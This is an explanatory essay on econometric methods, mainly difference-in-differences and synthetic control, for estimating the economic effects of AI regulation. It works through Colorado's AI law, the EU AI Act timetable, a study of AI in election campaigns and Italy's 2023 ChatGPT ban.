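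We can't tell from the four numbers which estimate is right. If the adopter would have added 20 postings without the law, as the average donor did, it would have reached 120, and the law added 80. If its postings would have doubled, as the donors' did, the law had no effect on them. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey, notes that if parallel trends hold in levels, they will generally not hold in logs, and vice versa.

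Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes essentially only if adoption is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes in each place stays the same over time, or the population is a mixture of firms that are as good as randomly assigned and firms whose outcome distribution is stable. The first two conditions are implausible because states choose their own laws and AI use is growing fast. The third requires the growing firms to have the same distribution of AI use in the adopter and the donor pool, which is also doubtful if the adopter has more software firms.

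Analysts can check one consequence of this result by taking the share of the adopter's firms in each band of the outcome before the law and adding the donors' change in that share. If trends are parallel on every scale, no total can be negative. Suppose the share of donor firms that post no AI jobs fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while only 20 per cent of the adopter's firms posted none before the law. The implied share for the adopter is −10 per cent, so trends can't be parallel on every scale and the analyst has to justify the one used. Roth and Sant'Anna ran this check on American minimum-wage increases. They could reject the hypothesis that trends were parallel on every scale for 2007 to 2015 but not for 2010 to 2015, and they warn that passing the check doesn't prove much.

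SCD handles proportional growth better than DiD does. If all states grow at the same percentage rate, each state's change is proportional to its size, so a mixture of donors with the adopter's average size will match its changes in every year. Suppose nine donor states have 5 postings each and one has 155, for an average of 20. SCD puts about 63 per cent of the weight on the large state, and the mixture rises from 100 to 200, matching the adopter, so the estimate is zero even in levels.

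This works only because one donor is larger than the adopter. If the largest donor had 60 postings, no mixture could rise by more than 60, and SCD would estimate an effect of +40 for a law that did nothing. The analyst could at least see the problem in the poor fit before the law. Fast growth therefore mainly increases DiD's matching error, and is a problem for SCD when the adopter is an outlier.

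Using logs removes most of the problem if states grow at similar percentage rates, and the analyst can convert the estimated counterfactual back into jobs. But logs require outcomes above zero, and many small states have quarters with no AI funding rounds or patents.

### New models change which states grow fastest

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses annual reports to measure AI use in large American companies. The share using AI in production or deeply in their business processes rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 21 per cent in 2025. Among technology companies it was 62 per cent in 2025. The paper treats the release of ChatGPT as a break in the data.

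Because technology companies adopted AI so much faster, a break like this affects each state according to its industries, and it can bias SCD badly. In an invented example, AI hiring before ChatGPT depends mostly on research universities, which are strong in both the adopter and state H. AI jobs per 1,000 postings rise by 2 a year in those two states and by 1 a year in state I, so SCD puts all its weight on H. After ChatGPT, hiring depends mostly on software companies, which are numerous in the adopter and state I. AI jobs per 1,000 postings now rise by 6 in both of those states and by 3 in H. If the law has no effect, the SCD estimate is +3. DiD with equal weights compares the adopter with an average rise of 4.5, so its estimate is +1.5, half the error.

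A break in technology raises SCD's extrapolation error if the weights rely on earlier data, and it raises DiD's matching error if the adopter's industries differ from the average donor's. Neither problem goes away after the first break, because later models can shift demand towards different industries. For example, a model that writes code well may favour software-heavy states, and a later one that handles insurance claims may favour others.

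The obvious remedy is to fit SCD's weights only on data from after ChatGPT's release, but for a law that takes effect in January 2026, this leaves twelve full quarters. Under Rincón and Song's condition, quarterly data can then support only about a dozen donors.

It seems better to choose those donors by industry, much as Basu and Small paired counties by lasting traits, than by past AI hiring. Geography is a poor substitute for industry. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), which uses a Census Bureau survey of firms, finds that states in the same region are on different paths of AI adoption.

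### A few companies in a few states

AI activity is also very uneven across states. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) puts California's share of American use of the chatbot Claude at 25.3 per cent, followed by New York with 9.3, Texas with 6.7 and Virginia with 4.0. If use doubled everywhere, California's total would rise by 25.3 per cent of the original national total, but no weighted average of donor states could rise by more than New York's 9.3 per cent. An analyst who used totals would therefore estimate an effect of at least 16 points for a California law that did nothing. This gap is the unavoidable part of the matching error in the theorem.

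Dividing use by population helps a good deal. California then ranks third, behind the District of Columbia and Utah. Use in the District of Columbia is 3.82 times what its share of the working-age population would predict. But a state with 1 per cent higher income per person still has about 1.8 per cent higher use per person, although income explains less than half of the variation. Richer states also propose more AI bills, so income is an obvious trait to match on.

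Concentration among companies is harder to fix. In a data set of more than 500 companies over ten years, Yu and colleagues found that the technology sector's surge in capital spending came from fewer than half a dozen companies over two years. If one such company starts a $10 billion project in the adopting state in the quarter after an AI law takes effect, both DiD and SCD count all $10 billion as an effect of the law.

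If the project is in a donor state, the error depends on that state's weight. In the California tobacco study, synthetic control gave Utah a weight of 0.334, so a $10 billion project there would raise the comparison by $3.34 billion. With equal weights on all 38 donors, the same project would raise the comparison by only $0.26 billion. Because synthetic control tends to put its weight on a few donors, shocks to single companies usually raise its extrapolation error more than they raise DiD's matching error. The exception is a DiD that weights donors by their number of firms and includes one very large state. An analyst should at least repeat the estimate without each heavily weighted donor in turn, and without the largest companies.

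### Laws that come with other policies

Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, point out that state policymakers rarely change one law at a time. If a state requires audits of hiring software and in the same session pays companies to build AI laboratories there, a comparison with other states measures the combined effect of both policies. Suppose the subsidy adds 2 AI jobs per 1,000 postings and the audit rule removes 1. Even with a perfect comparison group, both DiD and SCD would estimate a gain of 1 AI job per 1,000 postings.

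States that regulate AI may often subsidise it too, and so may some of the states in their donor pools. In the UC Davis data, most AI legislation concerns funding and economic development, product safety, or institutions for governing AI, and Democratic states focus on funding and economic development. The EU poses the same difficulty because it has an industrial policy for AI as well as AI rules.

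The best remedy is to find donor jurisdictions that adopted a similar subsidy without the rule. If there aren't any, the analyst can only estimate the combined effect of the rule and the subsidy, or look for an outcome that the rule affects and the subsidy doesn't.

Federal policy can also bundle another change with a state's AI law. Denford and colleagues describe a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and allowed the government to withhold infrastructure funds from states that don't comply. For a law that took effect in January 2026, any loss of federal money would affect adopters but not donors, at almost the same time as the law.

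A related mistake is to group different laws as one. Parinandi's team classify a 2022 Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition as consumer protection, but not a 2020 Utah law that set up AI partnerships between universities and companies. A variable that records only whether a state has "an AI law" would treat these two as the same. This mistake is easy to make with the standard database, in which Bhargava and Soliman found that nearly 400 of the 1,500 AI bills had nothing to do with AI. Rubinstein and colleagues add that states can differ in how strictly they enforce even identical laws. Grouping doesn't raise either method's error in estimating the average effect in the states concerned, but that average may not match the effect of any law a state passed.

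### A study of AI in election campaigns

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) applied a standard DiD to AI laws. By the end of 2025, 26 American states had laws that prohibit deceptive AI-generated election material or require campaigns to label it. They collected websites, posts on X and emails from candidates for office between 2023 and 2025, and used AI detectors to score each candidate's material from 0 (no AI) to 1 (all AI). They then tested whether candidates used less AI once their state's law was in force.

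Their regression was a DiD with state and year effects. The state effects remove anything about a state that stays the same, such as its political culture or media market, and the year effects remove anything that changes equally everywhere, such as better AI tools. The regression also adjusted for incumbency, party, funding, special elections and the partisan lean of the district. The law's status changed in 14 states during the period.

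| Candidates | Number | Difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The paper finds no overall association, and a reduction only among federal candidates. It describes the federal reduction as modest, but a drop of 0.035 would be more than half the average House candidate's 2024 score of 0.062. It also cautions that the differences aren't evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

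The state effects seem to matter. In another regression, the researchers treated differences between states as random variation instead of removing them completely. Candidates under disclosure laws then had about 6 per cent more AI content than those under no law, and candidates under prohibitions had about 15 per cent more. The sign would reverse if the states that legislated already had more AI content in their campaigns. But the two regressions also differ in their samples and in how they measure AI use, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

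State and year effects don't control for factors that change differently across states. If AI use in campaigns was growing faster in the states that legislated, this would hide a real reduction caused by the laws. The scale of the outcome is also a problem. The researchers applied a transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large values, but it hardly changes numbers as small as 0.06, and the federal estimate is the same without it, so they are effectively estimating a DiD in levels. This assumes that, without the laws, candidates' scores would have risen by the same number of points everywhere, in a period when the average score of House candidates more than doubled, from 0.062 in 2024 to 0.135 in 2025.

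The federal result has a more basic weakness. By the study's count, 938 of its 956 federal candidates ran in 2024. A state effect absorbs any state whose candidates all ran under the same rules, so only the nine special elections of 2023 and 2025, held in Virginia, Rhode Island, Utah, Florida, Arizona, Texas and Tennessee, can provide a comparison over time. By the study's dates for the laws, only Utah's rules changed between its special election and the 2024 general election. The federal estimate therefore seems to depend on at most two candidates in one Utah race. With a single adopter, the study's clustered standard errors are far too small, so a confidence interval that excludes zero is very little evidence of an effect.

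The pooled result is better supported, but it is also hard to interpret. Most of the laws cover only deceptive material, while the detectors flag any use of AI, including a routine paragraph about road repairs. A law could eliminate deceptive videos without changing this measure, especially since the researchers didn't analyse video. They also had no usable content for about 45 per cent of candidates. SCD would not be a practical alternative, because three years of data provide too few periods to fit any weights.

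### How the outcomes compare

Job postings are probably the best outcome for studying an AI law with either method. They are available monthly for every state, and measuring AI jobs as a share of all postings removes differences in size and much of the influence of a few large employers. The main risks are that legislatures act when the labour market is strong and that new AI models benefit some industries more than others. Comparing states with similar industries and unemployment at least partly addresses both risks. Parallel trends is plausible after those adjustments, provided that firms neither reacted early nor moved their hiring across state lines.

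**AI adoption**, meaning the share of firms that use AI, is a more direct measure, but the DiD estimate depends on the scale used. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Suppose 20 per cent of firms use AI in the adopting state and 5 per cent in the donors, and that the odds of using it double everywhere. The adopter reaches 33.3 per cent and the donors 9.5 per cent. DiD in percentage points gives an effect of +8.8 points, while DiD in logs gives a reduction of about 12 per cent. Only a DiD in log odds gives zero. Because these estimates depend on the states' starting points, the analyst should compare states at a similar stage of adoption.

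The Census Bureau also changed the question in the main American survey. Until October 2025, it asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 10 per cent said yes in the last survey with that wording. From November 2025, it asked about use in any business function, and Yu and colleagues report that 19.8 per cent said yes in late April 2026. The new wording applies in every state, but it probably raises reported use more in states with many offices than in states with many farms. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for the effect of a law that came into force in January 2026. Year effects can't remove it, and SCD's weights, fitted on answers to the old question, may not suit the new one.

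**Patents** change slowly, so their trends may look parallel for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to an AI law. For example, research that began after ChatGPT's release takes time to produce patents, which may appear at about the time the first AI laws took effect. The US patent office also normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most applications from January 2026 will stay secret until July 2027. Researchers using either method will have to wait for these data, and by then other things that affect patenting will have changed.

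**Share prices** have one theoretical advantage. Investors try to price in what they know, so past movements in the logarithm of a price do little to predict future ones. This is close to the condition that Ghanem and colleagues require when lawmakers act on past outcomes, with ρ near 1. But a listed company sells in many states, and the location of its headquarters doesn't determine which AI laws it has to follow. The comparison therefore has to be between companies more and less exposed to the law, and AI news moves technology shares more than others in any given week. Company valuations are also skewed. In Yu's data, the median ratio of market value to book value is 1.43 and the highest is 47.75, so logs are essential.

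**Venture funding** is the worst of these outcomes. A single large round can exceed everything else a state's startups raise in a year, and in many states the quarterly total is sometimes zero, so the analyst can't take logs. SCD is likely to overfit by picking donors that happened to have large rounds in the same quarters as the adopter. DiD avoids this, but a large round in the adopting state will still hide any plausible effect of the law. Counting the startups that raise money, rather than the dollars, gives each company the same influence and makes parallel trends more plausible, but the analyst can't tell from the counts whether the law changed the size of the largest investments.

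## When does an AI law begin to affect firms, and which firms escape it?

Job postings suit either method only if firms did not react before the law started or move their hiring to the donor states. The first condition is hard to confirm. Colorado, for example, passed one of the first broad American laws on AI in 2024, then postponed it and replaced it before it had applied to anyone.

### Which date counts as the start?

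Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026. The law would have required companies that use AI for "consequential decisions" about people, such as hiring or lending, to guard against algorithmic discrimination, assess each system's impact and keep a risk management policy. In August 2025, legislators in a special session couldn't agree on amendments and instead moved the start to 30 June 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). The AI company xAI sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

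On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the old law with a lighter one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new law drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management policy. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool will influence such a decision, and offer a human review if it goes against them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation where that is possible, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Some firms may therefore adjust only gradually.

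As of early December 2026, neither law has applied to a single decision. Whatever Colorado's firms have done so far, they did in expectation.

Suppose Colorado's AI postings would have moved exactly in line with the donors' if the state had never legislated. Suppose also that firms cut AI hiring after the signing, restored some of it after the postponement and more after the replacement, then cut it slightly again when the new law started. By early 2027, Colorado has 0.4 fewer AI jobs per 1,000 postings than its comparison. These invented gaps give four different DiD estimates for the same quarter.

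| Baseline: last full quarter before | Colorado's gap in that quarter | DiD estimate for early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| the signing | 0 | −0.4 |
| the postponement | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| the replacement | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| the new law's start | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, explain the pattern by separating the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. If trends would have been parallel without the decision, then

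DiD = effect of the policy − anticipation effect in the baseline period

If the baseline is just before the new law starts, this is −0.4 − (−0.2), or −0.2, which misses half the effect because firms had already reacted. The formula also requires that every decision leads to implementation, and that the decision affects later outcomes only through implementation. Neither condition holds in Colorado. The state never implemented SB 24-205, and a company that left to avoid the law may not return even though the legislature changed its mind.

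Only the signing date gives an estimate with a clear meaning, which is the effect of everything Colorado has done about AI since May 2024, compared with never having legislated. The +0.6 can't be read as the effect of the postponement. That would require knowing how Colorado would have fared if the February date had stood, and the donors can't show this because they were not waiting for such a law.

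How firms reacted is poorly documented. The Sum & Substance's *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law* (autumn 2024) describes some businesses as already pulling back their use of AI, more than a year before the law was due to start. In February 2026 the data company Palantir, one of Colorado's largest public companies, announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 had listed the AI law as a risk, according to The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), but Palantir gave no official reason for the move.

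The larger numbers in the debate are projections or stated intentions, not measurements of the law's effect. Denver7, a television station, quotes a think tank's estimate that the original law could lead to the loss of 30,000 technology jobs. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that a third of small businesses nationwide say they would scale down AI under rules like Colorado's or California's. The evidence gives reason to doubt January 2027 as a starting date, but it is far too thin to show how large any early reaction was.

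### What a late date does to the weights

Dating the law's effect too late distorts the baseline in both DiD and SCD, and it also distorts the weights in SCD. In the next example, the governor signs the law at the end of quarter 2, firms begin to hold back immediately, and the law takes effect in quarter 5.

| AI jobs per 1,000 postings | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
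| Adopter without the law (never observed) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| State L (80% of donor firms) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| State M (20% of donor firms) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The true effect in quarter 5 is −3. An analyst who treats the law as starting at its signing fits SCD's weights on quarters 1 and 2, puts all the weight on L, and gets −3. DiD gives −2.4 because weighting by head count puts some weight on M.

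Now the analyst uses the official start instead. Quarter 4 becomes the baseline, so the estimates leave out the 2 jobs already lost. SCD also fits its weights on all four quarters before that start. In the last two, the adopter grew as slowly as M, so SCD moves 79 per cent of the weight to M and its estimate shrinks to −0.2. DiD keeps its head-count weights and gives −0.8, which makes SCD the worse method here, although it was the better one with the right date.

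Backtests fail in the same way. If the analyst holds out quarters 3 and 4, SCD's errors are −1 and −2 and DiD's are −0.8 and −1.6, so the analyst would choose DiD, even though SCD's errors exactly equal the law's early effect.

Abadie (2021) advises analysts who see signs of anticipation to backdate the law to before any reaction could have begun. Going back too far doesn't in itself bias synthetic control, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period and the early effects can be zero. But it does shorten the pre-law record. There were 17 full months between ChatGPT's release and the signing of Colorado's law, enough for about 16 donors under Rincón and Song's condition. Dating the law to January 2027 would give 49 months, but 32 of them may already reflect the law's effect.

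### The EU's moving timetable

The EU's AI Act starts in stages, so an analyst has to choose a date for each set of duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the AI Office's full enforcement role |
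| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendment containing the two delays entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission had proposed the delays on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 after failing to reach a deal in April, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review gives the old and new dates for stand-alone systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the date of the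 new bans. Other duties kept their August 2026 date, according to ComplexDiscovery.

For eight months, European firms did not know whether the high-risk rules would start on time. A firm that had begun preparing in 2024 may have stopped in November 2025. An analyst who dates the high-risk rules to August 2026 would be testing for the effect of duties that did not apply that month, when other duties did. The Act also covers providers outside Europe that sell AI there, which leaves few large AI companies in the donor pool unaffected.

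### When the law reaches the donors

Spillover can make a donor a bad comparison even if it has no law. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, show that DiD then measures the effect on the adopter minus the effect on the donors. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, derive the same result for synthetic control, where the weights decide how much each donor's contamination matters. Both come to

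estimate = effect on the adopter − Σⱼ wⱼ × (law's effect on donor j)

apart from the ordinary matching error. For DiD, wⱼ is donor j's share of the firms.

Suppose a law lowers AI hiring in the adopting state by 3 jobs per 1,000 postings. The only donor the law also reaches is a neighbouring state with a similar economy. That state has 20 per cent of the donor firms, but SCD gives it 70 per cent of the weight.

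| What happens in the neighbour | DiD estimate | SCD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Employers apply the adopter's rule there too, and AI hiring falls by 1 | −2.8 | −2.3 |
| Employers move AI jobs there, and AI hiring rises by 1 | −3.2 | −3.7 |

Firms that apply the strictest rule everywhere pull the estimate towards zero. A national employer may redesign its hiring software to satisfy Colorado and use the new version in every state. If all firms did this, the law would change hiring everywhere by the same amount and both methods would report no effect. Mealli and Viviens point out that an estimate of zero could therefore mean either that the law had the same effect everywhere or that it had none. A non-zero estimate can also have the wrong sign, since a negative number may mean only that the donor states gained more than the adopter.

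Firms that move push the estimate away from zero. The −3 is still correct for the adopting state, which did lose those jobs, but it overstates the loss to the country. The size of the bias depends on how the data record location. Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) places Palantir's new headquarters, at least at first, in a shared office. Data that assign a company's whole workforce to its head office would show thousands of jobs leaving Colorado for Florida at once. Job postings list where the work is, so they would show a move only if the work moved.

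In the example, SCD is affected more because the donor most similar to the adopter is also the one that the law reaches. This is probably common. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) includes a simulation in which synthetic control puts too much weight on the donors most correlated with the adopter, which also have the largest spillovers. When there are several adopters, they also affect each other, a problem that Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates from the contamination of donors. If Colorado and a neighbour passed the same rule, one compliance programme would serve both, and the estimate would be the combined effect of the two laws, not the effect of either alone.

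### California and the executive order

California is the obvious donor for a study of AI firms, but it has its own AI laws, including one for the largest developers. In 2025 it adopted detailed rules on automated decisions that resemble Colorado's new law but go further in letting people opt out. Under the rules as adopted, businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law is due to start.

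The bias that California's own rules introduce into DiD depends on which firms are in the data. Suppose California has 12 per cent of all donor firms but 30 per cent of those that post AI jobs, and its rules lower its AI postings by 2 per 1,000. In a sample of all firms, the comparison is 0.24 too low, so a Colorado effect of −1 appears as −0.76. In a sample of AI-hiring firms, the comparison is 0.6 too low and the effect appears as −0.4. Restricting the sample to the firms the law most concerns therefore makes the bias larger. SCD's weight on California depends on past fit and might be zero, so the analyst has to check it. A rule whose effect is already complete and stable in the baseline period does not bias either method, because subtracting the baseline removes it, but California's rules are too recent for that.

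Abadie advises removing any donor that adopts a similar policy. But 44 states have at least one AI law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*. Dropping all of them would leave six donors for a study of Colorado, and the smallest possible placebo p-value would be 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. The analyst has to decide which laws are similar enough to matter. For a study of hiring software, a ban on political deepfakes probably isn't similar enough to exclude a donor.

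The executive order of December 2025, which threatened lawsuits and the loss of federal funds, applied to every state at once. Loeb & Loeb's lawyers note that such an order can't invalidate a state law, though it can discourage states from passing more. Fewer new state laws would help preserve the donor pool.

If the order had changed hiring by the same amount everywhere, it would drop out of both estimates. It more likely mattered most where there was a law to challenge. Suppose it raised AI hiring by 0.5 in Colorado and California, because firms now doubted that the rules would last, and had no effect elsewhere. With 30 per cent of the weight on California, DiD's comparison rises by 0.15. A Colorado law that would have lowered hiring by 1 without the order now has an estimated effect of −0.65. Its actual effect under the order is −0.5, so 0.15 of the estimated reduction is bias. The difference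 between −1 and −0.5 is a real change in the law's effect, and we can't learn from the data what the law would have done under a friendlier federal government.

A later federal step concerned Colorado more directly. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the new version of Colorado's law, according to lawyers at Arnold & Porter. The estimate will include any reaction to that proposal in Colorado, however the comparison jurisdictions are weighted.

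### Dropping or correcting exposed donors

The simplest remedy for spillover is to drop the donors that the law may have reached. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how defining exposure too broadly removes good comparisons and reduces statistical power, while defining it too narrowly leaves contaminated donors in the study.

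Dropping a donor because the treatment may have affected it can make a synthetic control much worse. In the best-known study of German reunification, Austria makes up 42 per cent of synthetic West Germany, and reunification may well have affected Austria too. Dropping Austria considerably worsens the fit before 1990, and Di Stefano and Mellace find that the estimated loss in West German income is then about 42 per cent larger on average than under their own method. Abadie suggests keeping such a donor and reasoning about the direction of the bias. If reunification also hurt Austria, the estimate that includes Austria is a lower bound on the damage to West Germany.

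Di Stefano and Mellace's method keeps the exposed donor and corrects for it. The analyst builds a synthetic control for the adopter and another for the exposed donor, each allowed to use the other. With a single exposed donor,

effect on the adopter = (adopter's estimate + w × donor's estimate) ÷ (1 − w × l)

where w is the donor's weight in the synthetic adopter and l is the adopter's weight in the synthetic donor. In the earlier example, the neighbour's AI hiring fell by 1, w is 0.7, and SCD estimated −2.3 for the adopter. Let l be 0.5. The neighbour's own estimate is then −1 − 0.5 × (−3) = +0.5, which has the wrong sign, because half of its comparison is the adopter. The formula gives (−2.3 + 0.35) ÷ 0.65 = −3, the true effect.

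The correction requires a good match for the exposed donor as well as the adopter, and the analyst must list the exposed donors in advance. It also magnifies errors when each state has a large weight in the other's synthetic control. If w and l are both 0.9, the analyst divides by 0.19, so any error in the numerator grows about fivefold. If firms apply one rule nationwide, nearly every donor is exposed, and few if any unaffected states remain for comparison.

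*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) proposes identifying contaminated donors by checking whether their outcomes after the law match predictions based on their earlier outcomes. This is attractive when the donor pool is large. In AI hiring, though, a new model can shift a donor's outcomes away from those predictions as easily as a neighbour's law can.

### Leaving out a window

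To handle anticipation, the analyst can leave out the months in which firms may have been reacting early, then use data from before those months to set the weights and the baseline and data from after them to estimate the effect. A common formal version of this approach, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, assumes that firms react at most a known number of periods ahead.

The window for Colorado's new law would have to run from May 2024 to December 2026. With SCD, the analyst would fit weights on 17 months of data and carry them across 32 months in which AI hiring changed a great deal, so the extrapolation error would probably be large. DiD doesn't need to fit weights, but its parallel-trends assumption would have to hold over the same gap. Even then, the estimate would include whatever firms did because of the abandoned law. A shorter window, covering only the weeks around a signing, requires less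 extrapolation and is enough when firms rushed or delayed decisions only briefly.

### Triple differences

A law that covers some firms in a state and not others allows a third comparison. The analyst runs a DiD on the covered firms, runs another on the uncovered ones, and subtracts the second from the first:

triple difference = (change for covered − change for uncovered firms in the adopting state) − (the same gap in the donor states)

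| Change in AI jobs per 1,000 postings | Covered firms | Uncovered firms |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | +1 | +4 |
| Donor states | +5 | +6 |

DiD on covered firms alone gives 1 − 5 = −4. The triple difference is (1 − 4) − (5 − 6) = −2. The uncovered firms in the adopting state also lagged their counterparts, by 2, and the triple difference subtracts this lag on the assumption that it came from something that affected the whole state, such as a lost subsidy. This is an advantage with one adopter, since neither DiD nor SCD can remove the effect of such an event. The covered and uncovered firms need not have parallel trends. *Matched Triple-Differences* (2026) calls the weaker requirement "parallel gaps", meaning that without the law the gap between the two kinds of firm would have changed by as much in the adopting state as in the donors.

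Spillover also undermines the triple difference. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, prove that if the law also affects uncovered firms in the adopting state, the triple difference equals the effect on covered firms minus that spillover. Suppose the uncovered firms lagged because they supply the covered ones and cut AI hiring along with them. Then the true effect is −4, but the triple difference is −2. The table looks the same whether a subsidy or the law caused the lag. If uncovered firms had instead hired the AI staff that covered firms let go, the triple difference would have exaggerated the effect.

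To fix this, they split the uncovered firms into those the law might reach indirectly and those it can't, and use only the latter as the comparison. They tried it on a special economic zone around the ports of Campania, Italy, which gave tax credits to certain industries. They estimate that the zone raised employment by about 6.8 per cent in those industries and 3.8 per cent in others nearby. The ordinary triple difference understated the main effect.

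Colorado may have too few firms outside the law's reach, because the new law covers employers in any industry that use automated tools to make hiring decisions. The analyst could define "uncovered" as firms that don't use such tools, but a firm might stop using them because of the law and so join the comparison group. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) assumes that eligibility never changes, so the classification should use something fixed before May 2024, such as a firm's industry or the software it used then.

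The method does not help with firms that apply one rule everywhere either. They are covered firms in the donor states, and De Nicolò and colleagues show that spillover there also biases the triple difference. Limiting the donor sample to firms that operate in a single state would avoid this bias but would mean comparing large employers with small ones.

When outcome changes among a state's covered and uncovered firms are equally noisy, the triple difference is more precise than DiD only if the correlation between those changes is above 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, the triple difference has twice the variance of DiD and a confidence interval about 41 per cent wider. Controlling for firm characteristics also takes more care than in DiD. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that subtracting one adjusted DiD from another can give badly biased results, and that when states adopt at different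 dates, the analyst can't simply pool all the states that have yet to adopt as a comparison group. In the usual regression, China's emissions trading scheme had a statistically significant effect on low-carbon patents, but their estimator gave a smaller and statistically insignificant effect.

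## What do studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban show?

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 began almost overnight, applied to one country and ended four weeks later, unlike Colorado's law, whose start date has shifted. At least four research teams have used the ban to study what happens when people and firms suddenly lose access to generative AI.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI paused ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 after discovering a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access from Italian internet addresses on Friday 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for users to object to training on their data.

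*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found no earlier press report that a ban was coming, so firms had no time to react in advance. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was responding to a privacy breach, not to the state of the economy, so its decision probably had little to do with how Italian firms would otherwise have performed. Few other policies could change during the four weeks the ban lasted.

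The control countries were also affected to some extent. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations on 11, 13 and 24 April, so investors may have feared bans there too.

### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues asked whether the ban hurt the listed companies that stood to gain most from generative AI. They counted a company as exposed if it belonged to the information industry or to professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could do or assist an unusually large share of the work. They left out finance, which is also highly exposed, partly because of the turmoil in European banking that spring. They paired each of 228 Italian companies with one from the UK or the rest of the EU in the same industry, with a similar market value and profitability. Then they compared share returns from 31 March to 28 April, using the regression

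return = β₁ (Italian × exposed) + β₂ (exposed) + β₃ (Italian) + controls

The headline result, a loss of about 9 per cent, is β₁, estimated at −8.7 points (standard error 3.6), or −9.2 points (standard error 3.0) when the regression also allows for differences between industries. The coefficients of the first regression give each group's return relative to unexposed companies outside Italy.

| Return during the ban, in percentage points | Unexposed companies | Exposed companies | Gap |
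|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the EU and the UK | 0 | +4.7 | +4.7 |
| Italy | +2.7 | −1.3 | −4.0 |

The 9 per cent estimate is the difference between two gaps, not the share of their value that exposed Italian companies lost. Those companies lagged other Italian companies by 4 percentage points in a month when exposed companies elsewhere beat other companies in their own countries by 4.7 points. More than half of the estimate therefore comes from the outperformance of exposed companies outside Italy.

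This design is a difference-in-differences in returns, as the paper describes it, but a triple difference in prices, because a return is already a change in price. It assumes that without the ban, the gap between exposed and unexposed companies would have been the same in Italy as elsewhere. If the ban helped some unexposed companies, their gains also count towards the 9 per cent. This could have happened if, as the researchers argue, the ban protected large, established companies from smaller rivals. Small and young Italian companies did about 7 points worse than large and old ones, relative to the same gap abroad, and the ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

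The estimate is similar with other ways of matching and with UK companies as the only controls, which addresses the concern that fear of further EU bans could have affected EU controls too. It is also similar, at −9.3 points, when returns are adjusted for movements in other European markets.

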